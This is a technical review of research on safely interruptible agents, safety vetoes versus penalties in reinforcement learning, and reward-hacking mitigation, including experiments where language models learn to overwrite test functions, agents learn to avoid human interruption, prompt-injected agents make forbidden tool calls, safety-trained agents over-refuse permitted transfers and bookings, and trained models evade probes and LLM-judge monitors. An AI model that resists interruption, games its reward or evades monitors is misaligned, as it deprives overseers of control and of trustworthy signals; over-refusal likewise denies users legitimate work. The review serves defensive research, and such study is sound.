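*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a human then shuts it down and carries it in. Those trips earn nothing, so the robot has more reason to stay inside, although carrying boxes is the more important job. A more capable robot might learn to disable its off switch. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, states the goal as an agent that neither seeks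 nor avoids interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong interrupt the agent by temporarily overriding its actions. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if what it learns still approaches the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. The override has to fail occasionally, though less and less often, or the agent might never explore the places where people stop it.

Whether a learner meets this definition depends on its update rule. Q-learning keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each state. It updates an entry using the best next action, whatever the agent did next, so overriding the agent doesn't change the values that the table converges to. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the next action the agent took, even if a human forced it.

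In one of the paper's examples, an agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, or move to a second state and earn 1 per step, but in the second state a human interrupts it at least half the time. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. Staying is worth 1.8, and moving is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 with them. Sarsa therefore learns to avoid the state where humans interrupt it. It becomes safe if its update draws the next action from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the human forced.

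*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) extended the theory to several agents learning together. In its example, Adam's self-driving car is ahead of Bob's on a narrow road. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, but never when Bob's car is close behind. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to tailgate, and Adam no longer dares to brake. Bob's car learned this from the interruptions of Adam's car, even though it was never interrupted itself.

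They define safety differently. The agents must keep exploring, and interruptions must not affect the next update, given the agents' current estimates and actions.

| Learner | Safe? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, one agent | Yes | Orseau and Armstrong |
| Sarsa, one agent | No | Orseau and Armstrong |
| Sarsa with the modified update | Yes | Orseau and Armstrong |
| An ideal, uncomputable agent for all deterministic computable environments | Yes, on average over time | Orseau and Armstrong |
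| Several Q-learners that see one another's actions | Yes | El Mhamdi and colleagues |
| Several Q-learners that see only their own actions | No | El Mhamdi and colleagues |
| The same, without the steps on which a human interrupted any agent | Yes | El Mhamdi and colleagues |
| Policy search, which includes policy gradients | Open | Orseau and Armstrong |

Apart from the one for the ideal agent, the positive results apply to lookup tables with a finite number of states. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work, so none of these theorems covers GRPO on a language model.

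Removing interrupted steps is the closest of these methods to a veto. It works because, in El Mhamdi and colleagues' model, an interruption depends on the situation and the chosen actions but not on what happens next, so the remaining steps are a fair sample of what each action leads to. If humans interrupt because of where an action led, deleting the interrupted steps also removes the bad outcome from the data.

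The forum post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* argues that deleting whole interrupted episodes can still bias the learner. In a made-up example, one action succeeds half the time. Another succeeds 40% of the time, fails 20% of the time, and in the remaining 40% leads somewhere worthless where a human steps in. Once the interrupted episodes are deleted, the second action seems to succeed two times in three, so the learner prefers it.

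An eligibility veto usually depends on how the rollout turned out, so removing vetoed rollouts before normalisation can have the same bias.

The nearest result for policy gradients is *SafeExplorer*, which leaves a recovery controller's steps out of the gradient. It still weights the agent's own steps by the reward for the whole episode, including the part under the controller, so the agent learns the consequences of needing a rescue. A safely interruptible agent is supposed to ignore those consequences. *SafeExplorer* has a different goal, and learning from them makes sense there because it assumes that the controller will stay on after training. On a simulated four-legged robot, the method reached its success threshold in all ten runs, while a version without this mask did so in two.

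### A limit on average violations

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning limits violations instead of excluding them. Each rollout has a reward *r* and a cost *c*, such as the number of collisions, and the goal is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le d$$

where *d* is the highest average cost that the designer allows. A common method trains the policy on *r* − λ*c* and adjusts the penalty λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, after each batch:

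$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\bar c - d)\big)$$

Here *c̄* is the average cost in the batch and η sets how fast λ changes. The penalty grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks while it is below.

Suppose a delivery agent can earn 0.6 by a permitted route or 1 by a forbidden shortcut. The shortcut has a cost of 1, and the limit on average cost is 0.1. While λ is below 0.4, the shortcut is worth more even after the penalty, so the agent takes it more often, the average cost exceeds the limit and λ rises. Above 0.4, the agent takes the shortcut less often, and λ falls once the average cost is under the limit. The two effects balance at λ = 0.4, where the agent takes the shortcut on 10% of deliveries and earns 0.64 on average. Both routes are then worth the same after the penalty, so the update doesn't reduce violations further. The agent takes the shortcut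 as often as the limit allows because that earns the most reward.

With 1,000 deliveries from this agent, a veto would exclude all 100 shortcuts from the training data. But clean training data doesn't guarantee a clean policy. Suppose the agent starts out taking the shortcut 30% of the time:

- With removal before normalisation, every eligible delivery earns 0.6, so all the advantages are zero and the agent goes on taking the shortcut 30% of the time.
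- With masking after normalisation, the average reward is 0.72. Permitted deliveries are below average, and the update makes the shortcut *more* common.
- Imitating only the permitted deliveries pushes the rate towards zero.

A veto therefore sets no bound on violations in deployment, whereas a constrained method at least aims for a stated rate.

A designer could set *d* to zero, which rules out violations in every rollout if costs are never negative. But λ then rises with every violation and can never fall. *SafeExplorer* argues that cost limits suit tasks where some failures are tolerable. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, limit the share of bad rollouts instead of the average cost. Each rollout is either acceptable or not, as with a veto, but only 90% of the policy's rollouts need to be acceptable.

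### When the penalty is fixed

A fixed penalty does not set a target violation rate, so the designer has to guess how large to make it. Raising it does not always reduce violations. In *TRACE*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to follow a person described in words. The robot earned 1 point for each step at the right distance and lost 5 for a collision. In scenes with similar-looking people, PPO training raised the success rate from 41.4% to 44.0%, but collisions rose from 11.0% to 13.8% of episodes.

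Doubling the collision penalty then raised the collision rate by 7 points and left success unchanged. Repeated evaluations of one policy differed by up to 1.4 points, and five ordinary training runs differed by about 2.5, so the 7-point rise is unlikely to be noise. A version of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier never learned a usable policy.

Lyu and colleagues trained only the part of the network that plans movement and froze the part that recognises the target, so the robot could learn to follow the person for longer but not to recognise them better. Some episodes that would have ended with the robot losing its target now ended in contact. This explains why a collision penalty might do little, though not why a larger one made things worse. Vetoing the collision episodes would still not have let the robot learn to recognise the person better. A separate program that slowed the robot when it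 estimated a high risk of collision did help. It changed fewer than 2% of steps, cut collisions to 9.8% and raised success to 46.0%.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation*, made the penalty so large that it works almost like a strict priority. During training, their robot, which follows written directions through a building, proposes two short paths, and a simulator tries both from the same position. The ordinary reward terms have weights between 0.25 and 10, but a path loses a further 100 if it hits something, comes within 15 centimetres of an obstacle or makes no progress. The researchers call this "approximately lexicographic", meaning that a safe path should beat an unsafe one however much progress the unsafe one makes.

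With two paths in a group, the size of the penalty hardly matters, because GRPO's formula gives the better path +1 and the worse one −1 however far apart their rewards are. If only one path is unsafe, it gets −1, as intended. If both are unsafe, the penalty of 100 cancels out and the less bad path gets +1, so this part of the update reinforces an unsafe path, whereas a veto would exclude both.

In a larger group, so heavy a penalty has another side effect. Suppose three safe paths earn 8, 4 and 0, and an unsafe path would have earned 0 before losing 100:

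| Treatment | Safe, 8 | Safe, 4 | Safe, 0 | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 100 | +0.66 | +0.58 | +0.49 | −1.73 |
| Removal before normalisation | +1.22 | 0 | −1.22 | vetoed |

The penalty makes the unsafe path much less likely, but the update then hardly distinguishes the best safe path from the worst. The veto keeps that distinction but does not directly make the unsafe path less likely.

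This training reduced contacts from 34.0 to 29.7 per 100 steps, with little change in how often the robot reached its goal. A separate network that chose among the proposed paths reduced contacts to 14.3 on its own. He, Cheng and colleagues did not test other penalty sizes.

### Accepting only clean successes

Yu accepted a rollout for training only if it succeeded (*u* = 1) without any forbidden tool calls (*v* = 0). The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, travel and office tasks while an attacker hides instructions in the data the agent reads. For example, a transaction record might contain an instruction to send money to the attacker.

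The model, Qwen3-8B, attempted each training task four times under each attack, as well as without attacks, producing 2,351 scored rollouts. Yu then fine-tuned it on a sample of the accepted rollouts and tested it on held-out tasks. Before training, 37.2% of the model's test rollouts contained a forbidden call and 12.4% of attacks succeeded.

Imitating successful rollouts reduced violations to 30.8% without a veto and 28.8% with one. The veto may have made no difference, since the first figure comes from a single run and the second is the average of three runs with a standard deviation of 2.0. Successful attacks fell to about 5.5% with or without the veto.

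The veto had little to remove because only 71 of 570 successful training rollouts contained a forbidden call. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where a forbidden change often makes the task fail anyway, only one of 152 successful rollouts collected with the gate on contained a violation.

### Learning to avoid what training leaves out

These results fit the main objection to safety vetoes, which is that a policy may not learn to avoid unsafe rollouts if it never trains on them. After imitating only clean successes, Yu's model still broke a rule in more than a quarter of its rollouts. GRPO with unsafe rollouts removed before normalisation would discourage them even less than imitation does.

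One response is to keep some of the unsafe rollouts as negative examples. Yu did this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of rollouts for the same task and makes the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. In each pair, the chosen rollout was a clean success and the rejected one contained a forbidden call. Yu cut off the rejected rollout right after the turn with that call. Yu trained on 113 pairs, starting from the model that had imitated clean successes. Three comparison runs changed only how Yu selected and cut the rejected rollouts.

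| Rejected rollouts | Share with a violation | Violations after training | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs, imitation only | | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Failures without a violation | 0% | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Rollouts where the attack succeeded | 54% | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| Any failures | 55% | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Rollouts with a violation | 100% | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

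The more of the rejected rollouts contained a violation, the fewer violations the model committed after training. Training against ordinary failures did not help, so the benefit came from the unsafe examples rather than from DPO itself. In a single run, just 28 pairs reduced violations from 29.5% to 17.3%. Violations also fell from 37.7% to 11.0% on an attack wording that the model had never seen. With the gate switched on at deployment, it intervened on 8.8% of rollouts instead of 39.2%.

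But part of the improvement came from avoiding useful tools. On travel tasks, the completion rate fell from 33.3% to 16.7%. The held-out travel tasks that required a change all involved creating a calendar event, and the model had stopped creating them. In banking, permitted transfers fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 rollouts. The clean training rollouts contained no transfers, so they couldn't teach the model to avoid only transfers to strangers rather than all transfers. But the model also stopped creating calendar events, even though the clean rollouts contained 25 permitted ones. On the airline tasks, the DPO-trained agent changed nothing in 60 simulated conversations, and the success rate fell from 40.0% to 31.7%.

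Yu also built 41 pairs of situations in which the same kind of call was permitted in one and forbidden in the other. The untrained model made the forbidden call in 56.1% of the pairs and the permitted call in 19.5%. After training, it never made the forbidden call and made the permitted call in 24.4%. The model had learned the distinction for payments and emails, but it withheld hotel bookings and calendar events whether or not they were permitted.

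Earlier work on simulated robots and driving tested vetoes and negative examples on recorded data. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, sort a fixed set of trajectories into two groups. The desirable group contains the safe trajectories with the highest rewards. The undesirable group contains every unsafe trajectory, however high its reward, along with the safe ones that earned least. Their method, TraC, gives each trajectory a score

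$$\psi = \sum_t \gamma^t\,\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

which is high if the new policy is more likely than a reference policy to take the same actions *a* in the same states *s*. The reference policy imitates the whole data set, α is a scaling constant, and γ gives later steps less weight. Training raises the score of desirable trajectories and lowers that of undesirable ones. A sigmoid function, which flattens out at both ends, turns the score into a probability. The pressure against a trajectory therefore fades once it has become unlikely. Directly minimising the log-probability would have no such stopping point, because a logarithm can fall without limit.

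The paper also reports results for imitating only the safe trajectories, which amounts to a veto that ignores reward. The results are averages over 38 tasks in three sets. Costs are relative to the limit, so a cost below 1 is within it.

| Training data | SafetyGym: reward, cost | BulletGym: reward, cost | MetaDrive: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trajectories | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.42, 2.06 |
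| Safe trajectories only | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
| TraC | 0.40, 0.92 | 0.61, 0.52 | 0.53, 0.55 |

The objection looks weaker here. Imitating only safe trajectories brought the average cost within the limit in all three sets, though not on every task. This baseline earned low rewards, but that doesn't count against the veto, because it copied safe trajectories whether their rewards were high or low. In three tasks, Gong and colleagues trained TraC on desirable trajectories alone. It earned high rewards at fairly low cost, and adding the undesirable ones improved it further. Training on undesirable trajectories alone gave very low rewards and sometimes very high costs, because the policy learned only what to avoid.

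Negative examples work better if the training signal identifies the unsafe step. When Yu cut the rejected rollouts after the forbidden call, 9.2% of test rollouts contained a violation, compared with 16.9% when the cut came at a random turn. Yu ran each version only once, and the uncertainty range for the difference reaches zero.

Yu's gate identifies the forbidden call, but many monitors only accept or reject the whole rollout. *TraCeS*, a later method by two of the TraC researchers, uses such labels to estimate which step made a rollout unacceptable. It trains a network to predict, after each step, the probability that the rollout is still acceptable. If the prediction goes from 0.98 to 0.97 and then to 0.19, TraCeS attributes most of the violation to the last step. Low and colleagues use these estimates as costs in constrained training, so rejected rollouts help the policy learn which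 steps to avoid.

In the experiments, Yu trained on stored rollouts. For an online version, where the model keeps sampling and learning, Yu would use the combined reward *u* − λ*v*, so the designer would have to choose λ after all.

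## Vetoes on reward hacking

Yu's comparison used stored rollouts. *Steering RL Training*, published on 29 December 2025, compared a veto with a penalty during online training. The researchers, who call the veto "screening", knew of no previous work that had used it against reward hacking.

### The experiment

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on 992 LeetCode puzzles that had the run_tests() loophole. Training ran for 200 steps, with 256 programs per step. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers.

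They counted a program as a hack if it failed the real tests but passed its own. If a program solved the puzzle and also wrote its own run_tests(), they counted it as a correct answer with an attempted hack. After training, they tested each model on 113 other puzzles, with ten answers per puzzle. They measured hacking with the loophole open and coding performance with it closed.

Without a safeguard, the model found the loophole in every run, typically after 80 to 100 steps. On the test puzzles, the trained models hacked in 79% of their answers. In another 14%, they solved the puzzle but still wrote their own test function. Models trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

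The researchers tried screening and a penalty of 3.0 with four kinds of monitor:

- The true labels, which make a perfect monitor.
- The true labels with random errors, so that either 90% or 70% were right.
- A probe trained to recognise hacks, using examples from models that had already learned to hack.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge, answering yes or no.

There were five settings, counting the two error levels separately. Each had three penalty runs and three screening runs, for 30 runs in total. The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, adding an instruction during training that encourages the hack and removing the instruction afterwards. This gave modest protection, and results varied widely between runs.

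### Hacking under a perfect monitor

With the true labels, the models hacked about 0% of the time after penalty training and 0.9% after screening. Hacks slowly became more common during the screening runs, although the researchers had expected screening to eliminate hacking because no hack entered the update.

They attribute this to related behaviour that the filter let through. A correct program with its own run_tests() earns the full reward and isn't a hack by their definition, so the update can reinforce writing that function. If the model then writes the function in a program that doesn't solve the puzzle, the result can be a hack. The penalty doesn't apply to those correct programs either, but it keeps the hacks in the update with a low reward, which discourages writing the function when the solution is wrong. Even without this related behaviour, a vetoed hack can gain some of the probability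 that failures lose, as in the three-answer example.

The low rate of 0.9% comes from runs of only 200 steps. When Wong and colleagues later trained for 400 steps, hacking emerged in four of ten runs with perfect screening.

Both treatments also produced models that solved more puzzles than those trained without the loophole. The researchers suggest that something similar to attempted hacking may occur even when there is no loophole. They report the gain as statistically significant, but their test averages the three runs for each puzzle before comparing results across puzzles, so it doesn't show whether another three runs would produce the same gain.

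### When the monitor makes mistakes

Across all the monitors, hacking ended above 20% in four of the 15 screening runs and one of the 15 penalty runs. In most runs, hacking was either suppressed completely or ended at a rate of 40–60%. The difference between the treatments is weak evidence that the penalty is more reliable. If they were equally reliable, chance would split five failures at least this unevenly about one time in three.

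Screening and the penalty differed most clearly with the judge. It caught about 85–95% of hacks, but only about half of its verdicts during training were right, because it also flagged many programs that weren't hacks. The model learned to hack in two of the three screening runs with this judge, while the penalty still protected against hacking. Both treatments greatly reduced coding performance.

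The probe worked better. No run with the penalty learned to hack, and each produced at most three hacks in about 51,000 rollouts. One of the three runs with screening did learn to hack. The probe's verdicts were right only 80% of the time in the penalty runs, yet those runs hacked less than the runs that used the 90% accurate labels, where the hacking rate averaged 15%. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect precursors of hacking.

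Recall may be a simpler explanation. The penalty runs contained almost no hacks, so nearly all the probe's mistakes there must have been false flags. The 90% labels missed one hack in ten, and each missed hack earned the full reward. Accuracy doesn't show this difference because it counts both kinds of mistake equally.

At equal monitor accuracy, screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more coding puzzles than penalised ones (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). The researchers attribute this to GRPO applying a penalty to the whole program, including its good code, which is consistent with the algebra for false flags. This estimate treats each run as a data point, so it accounts for differences between runs.

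### Over-screening

The researchers saw screening fail when the monitor flagged too many programs. In one run, the probe eventually flagged more than half of them. That left few programs in the update, and most of the honest ones had low rewards because correct answers were rare. The hacks that the probe missed therefore had a large influence, and soon most of the programs left in the update were hacks.

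A calculation shows how this can happen even if the monitor never gets worse. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 60% of honest programs, which makes about half its verdicts right when hacks are 20% of the batch. Suppose also that 20% of honest programs solve the puzzle. In a batch of 256, the average numbers are:

| Share of hacks in the batch | Programs left after screening | Missed hacks among them | Honest successes among them |
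|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87 | 5 | 16 |
| 60% | 56 | 15 | 8 |
| 90% | 33 | 23 | 2 |

At first there are three times as many honest successes as missed hacks. Once hacks make up 60% of the batch, missed hacks outnumber honest successes by almost two to one. Sampling replacements would restore the batch size but leave this ratio unchanged, because the same monitor would screen the new programs. Fewer false flags would help by leaving more honest successes in the update.

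The monitor also became less accurate in the runs that failed this way, so those runs don't show how much of the failure came from the smaller batch alone.

### A penalty that is too small

A penalty can fail even when the monitor stays accurate, as happened in one run with the 90% labels. Around step 50, a few missed hacks briefly raised the average reward for hacking above the average for all programs, so the update reinforced hacking. By about step 100, hacks made up around 20% of the batch. Their average reward was then 0.8, the figure that Wong and colleagues also give for such a monitor. A program that failed its tests without hacking received only 0.5 if the monitor didn't flag it, so hacking had the higher average reward on puzzles the model couldn't solve.

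The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4.0 would probably have prevented this. A caught hack would then earn −0.5, and the average reward for hacking would fall to −0.1. To illustrate the effect within a group, suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a puzzle that is too hard for it. Six are honest failures that compile, and ten are hacks, of which the monitor catches nine. For simplicity, the example assumes no false flags.

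| Treatment | Each caught hack (9) | Missed hack (1) | Each honest failure (6) | Sum over all ten hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 3.0 | −0.26 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +1.55 |
| Penalty of 4.0 | −0.63 | +3.40 | +0.38 | −2.27 |
| Removal before normalisation | vetoed | +2.45 | −0.41 | +2.45 |

The smaller penalty gives a caught hack the same reward as an honest failure, so no hack in the group scores worse than an honest failure. If the hacks are similar to one another, their advantages roughly add up, and the missed hack outweighs the nine caught ones. With the larger penalty, the caught hacks outweigh the missed one. The veto has the same problem as the smaller penalty, but it has no penalty size that can be increased to fix it. The researchers warn that a larger penalty would also do more damage whenever the monitor flags an honest program.

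This arithmetic shows when hacking is advantageous, but not whether the model will learn to hack in a particular run. With labels that are 70% right, hacking is worth even more, 1.4 on average, yet none of the three penalty runs with those labels ended above 20% hacking.

### What three runs can show

The researchers stress that a single run would often have led to the wrong conclusion. They saw each of these failures in only one or two runs, and three runs per setting can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. The comparison also used only one small model, which answered without reasoning first, and one main loophole.

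Wong, Engels and Nanda presented a version of the project, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, at a 2026 workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. It adds a medical chat task in which the model earns part of the reward for sycophancy. Models trained with the best interventions performed about as well as models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. The paper still identifies imperfect monitors and variation between runs as the main difficulties.

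Another limit is that every monitor in the December comparison was built with knowledge of the loophole. The researchers trained the probe on examples of it, and the judge's instructions listed overwriting the evaluation function as something to look for. A developer who knew about the loophole could often fix the tests instead.

### A veto without a hacking detector

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) proposes a veto that requires neither a description of the hack nor examples of it. The method, MCVL, is for agents that learn from single steps rather than whole rollouts. Such an agent stores each step as a *transition* (the state, action, reward and next state) in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from the buffer. MCVL determines whether a new transition may enter the buffer.

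The idea comes from older theoretical work on agents that can change their own goals. Such an agent should judge a change by the goals it has now, because the changed goals would approve of themselves. MCVL applies this to learning:

1. Before the main training, the agent learns from data without hacks. It trains one network to predict rewards and another, *Q*, to estimate the total future reward after an action.
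2. When a new transition arrives, the agent compares its reward with the prediction. If they are close, the transition enters the buffer without further checks.
3. Otherwise, the agent makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of updates. One copy learns from the buffer plus the new transition, and the other from the buffer alone.
4. Both copies then act from the same starting states in a simulation, and the agent's current networks score what they do.
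5. If the copy that learned from the transition scores lower, the agent discards the transition and restarts the episode. Otherwise it keeps the transition.

The score for *n* simulated steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\,\hat R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n\,Q(s_n,a_n)$$

where R̂ is the predicted reward for action *a* in state *s*, and γ is the discount factor. The current networks stay fixed during the comparison, so the suspicious reward can't change the standard that the agent uses to judge it.

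In Box Moving, one of the test environments, the agent is supposed to move a box upwards by stepping on arrows. A cell at the bottom gives an unearned reward of 5, but an agent that keeps collecting it also keeps moving the box down. The copy that learns from this reward returns to collect it again. The current reward network hasn't been trained on the bonus and has learned that moving the box down is bad, so it scores this copy lower and the agent discards the transition. In another version, the bonus is at the top and doesn't interfere with the task, and the agent accepts every transition even though the reward is just as surprising.

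MCVL isn't a pure eligibility veto, because the agent's decision to reject a transition depends on what it would learn from the reward. If the same step had earned an ordinary reward, the agent would have accepted it. But a high reward isn't enough to get a transition into the buffer, since the agent scores both copies with predicted rewards.

### Seven environments

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs in each.

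| Environment | Intended task | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | Collect a bonus whose use moves the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden cell | Cross the cell when no supervisor is present to impose the cost |
| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes | Step on a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Bring diamonds to a goal area | Flip a switch that makes rocks earn more than diamonds |
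| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Hold the arm in a small area for 15 steps to earn 50 points |
| Ant | Run forwards | Hit the ground hard at speed to trigger a faulty sensor |
| HalfCheetah | Run forwards | Lower the front of the body at speed to trigger a faulty sensor |

The ordinary learning algorithms learned the hacks. Opryshko and colleagues report that in all seven environments, MCVL's final performance on the intended task was comparable to that of an agent trained on the true reward. They also tried discarding every transition with a surprising reward. In Box Moving, this performed worse than comparing the two copies, because some surprising rewards are useful to learn from.

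Much of the protection may come from the clean data rather than from the veto. In another comparison, the researchers froze the reward network after the first stage and trained the agent on its predictions, with no veto. This agent matched one trained on the true reward in five of the seven environments. It did badly in Absent Supervisor, where nine of ten runs ended below the worst run with the true reward. It also failed in Tomato Watering, but MCVL had an advantage there because its simulation showed which tomatoes were really wet. The clear evidence for the veto itself therefore comes mostly from Absent Supervisor.

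In Box Moving, they also tried a penalty, keeping each rejected transition with a large negative reward instead of discarding it, but this worked less well. The penalised transitions taught the copies to avoid the hack too, so the forecasts no longer showed where a new hacking transition would lead, and the check became less reliable. This problem didn't arise on LeetCode, where penalties had an advantage, because the probe and the judge there didn't have to forecast future behaviour.

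### What the forecast guarantees and costs

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if each copy's score is within ε of its true value under the intended reward, MCVL rejects any transition that would make the forecast policy worse by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would make it better by more than 2ε. The margin is 2ε because MCVL compares two scores, each of which can be off by ε. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so small losses from many accepted transitions could still add up. Nobody can measure ε directly, because the agent can't observe the intended reward.

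MCVL depends heavily on what the agent learns first. Without any initial training in Box Moving, the agent hacked as much as it did under the ordinary algorithm, but 300 steps of initial training prevented hacking in every run. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected the initial training data in a version with the hack removed. On the robot tasks, random behaviour was enough because it almost never triggered the hack. If the reward network has already learned to reward the wrong behaviour, MCVL will let the agent pursue it. The researchers give the example of the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent learned to keep collecting boosts instead of following the track.

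Changes in appearance can also make the networks less reliable. In Absent Supervisor, MCVL detected the hacking transitions less consistently when the researchers showed ten supervisors instead of one, although the task was the same.

The forecasts slow training, even though the agent makes them only after a surprising reward. Training took 1.8 times as long on Reacher, 3.0 times on Ant and 4.2 times on HalfCheetah. Nearly all the experiments used the environment's true dynamics for the simulation. A learned simulation worked just as well in Box Moving, the only environment where the researchers report trying one.

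They did not test MCVL on a language model, where the training it requires would be a much bigger obstacle. By default, a check trains two copies of the agent for 5,000 updates each. The LeetCode runs lasted 200 steps, so checking even one program with that many updates would take far more training than the run itself.

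## Whether vetoes teach a model to evade its monitor

The arithmetic so far has mostly treated a monitor's error rates as fixed, but training can change the model in ways that make the monitor miss more hacks, which is called monitor evasion. This is a problem for both penalties and vetoes. A hack that the monitor misses keeps its full reward under either method, so training can select for such hacks.

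### Selection for being missed

Suppose a coding model has learned two kinds of hack, and the monitor catches 95% of one kind and 20% of the other. With the rewards that Wong and colleagues use, a successful hack earns 3.5. If the model solves 35% of the puzzles and hacks are still rare, the average reward is about 1.55. Holding that baseline fixed, the average push on each kind of hack is:

| Share that the monitor catches | Veto | Penalty of 3.0 |
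|---|---|---|
| 95% | +0.10 | −0.90 |
| 20% | +1.56 | +1.35 |

Under both methods, the hack that the monitor usually misses becomes more common relative to the other one. If the two start out equally common, the monitor's overall recall begins at 57.5% and falls towards 20%, although the monitor hasn't changed. The veto selects less strongly, with a gap of 1.46 between the two pushes instead of 2.25, because it gives a caught hack no negative weight.

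The methods differ more on programs that aren't hacks. The next table shows how much more weight a program gets when the monitor doesn't flag it than when it does. The veto figures assume that flagged programs are removed before normalisation.

| Program | Reward | Veto | Penalty of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack or honest success | 3.5 | +1.95 | +3.0 |
| Honest failure | 0.5 | −1.05 | +3.0 |

Under the penalty, avoiding a flag raises every program's reward by 3.0. Under the veto, a flagged program has no advantage, while an unflagged one has a negative advantage if it fails and a positive one if it succeeds. The update therefore favours flagged programs among failures and unflagged programs among successes. If the monitor flags honest programs at random, these effects cancel out on average (35% of +1.95 plus 65% of −1.05 is zero). A penalty with many false flags therefore pushes the model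 to lower its monitor score even when there are no hacks, but a veto with the same flags doesn't. When there are hacks, their rewards are high, so the update under a veto still favours hacks that avoid a flag.

### Three tasks, ten runs each

Wong and colleagues tested how much of this happens in practice. They trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks with a loophole in each, and repeated every experiment ten times, each time with the training data in a different order. Runs lasted 400 steps, or 200 for the biography task. The model answered without reasoning first.

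| Task | Reward | Hack | What the probe learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode puzzles | 3.0 for passing the tests, 0.5 for compiling | Replacing the test function | Deceptive answers on unrelated tasks |
| Medical chat | 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer, or 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis | Deliberately sycophantic answers |
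| Short biographies | Points for detail, accuracy and quality, with detail counting double | Inventing facts to add detail | Labelled examples of invented facts |

The second monitor was Qwen3 235B, a much larger model used as a judge. Its instructions described the task and reward hacking in general but didn't mention the loophole. On the coding task, the researchers counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers, or if the model degenerated until fewer than about 6% of its answers were correct.

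The first experiments applied a penalty of 3.0 to every flagged program. In most runs, the model still learned to hack, whether the probe or the judge did the flagging.

### Measuring evasion

A model can get past a probe in two ways. In *semantic evasion*, it exploits mistakes the probe was already making when training began. To measure this, Wong and colleagues fed the trained model's answers to the original model and applied the probe to the original model's activations. If the probe misses a hack in this test, the cause is the content of the text.

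In *representation evasion*, the trained model's activations change so that the same text gets a lower score from the probe. *Representation drift* measures this change as the probe's score when the trained model processes a text minus its score when the original model processes the same text. If a text scores 0.3 with the trained model and 0.6 with the original, the drift is −0.3. The coding probe's threshold was 0.48, so that text would no longer trigger a flag.

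In the runs with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and the activations drifted only after hacking had become the main behaviour. Drift in these runs averaged −0.24. It was strong at layer 22, where the probe read the activations, weaker at layer 18 and absent at layer 9. Drift is the more worrying kind of evasion because it may also disable other tools that read activations, and it would not show in the model's answers.

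Drift makes the old probe less reliable whatever the cause, but it doesn't prove that training targeted the probe. Reinforcing thousands of hacks might change how a model represents hacking even without a monitor. The drift was concentrated at layer 22, which suggests that the probe was the target, but the researchers had chosen that layer because hacks were easiest to recognise there, so a general change might also be most visible there.

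A judge reads only the text, so all evasion of a judge is semantic. In the first three runs with the judge penalty, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by 30% to 34% on the same runs. A different judge checking the finished model would therefore have missed many of the same hacks. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger or better-instructed judges might have done better.

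### Errors with a pattern

The researchers also trained with artificial monitors, made by randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the true labels. These suppressed hacking at least as well as the real monitors, and the resulting models solved at least as many puzzles. Yet the labels with 30% flipped were only 70% accurate, less than either the probe (76%) or the judge (86%) before training.

Average rewards explain only part of this. The table extends the earlier calculation for labels that are 90% right to the other monitors, using their error rates before training and the same penalty of 3.0:

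| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% right | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% right | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

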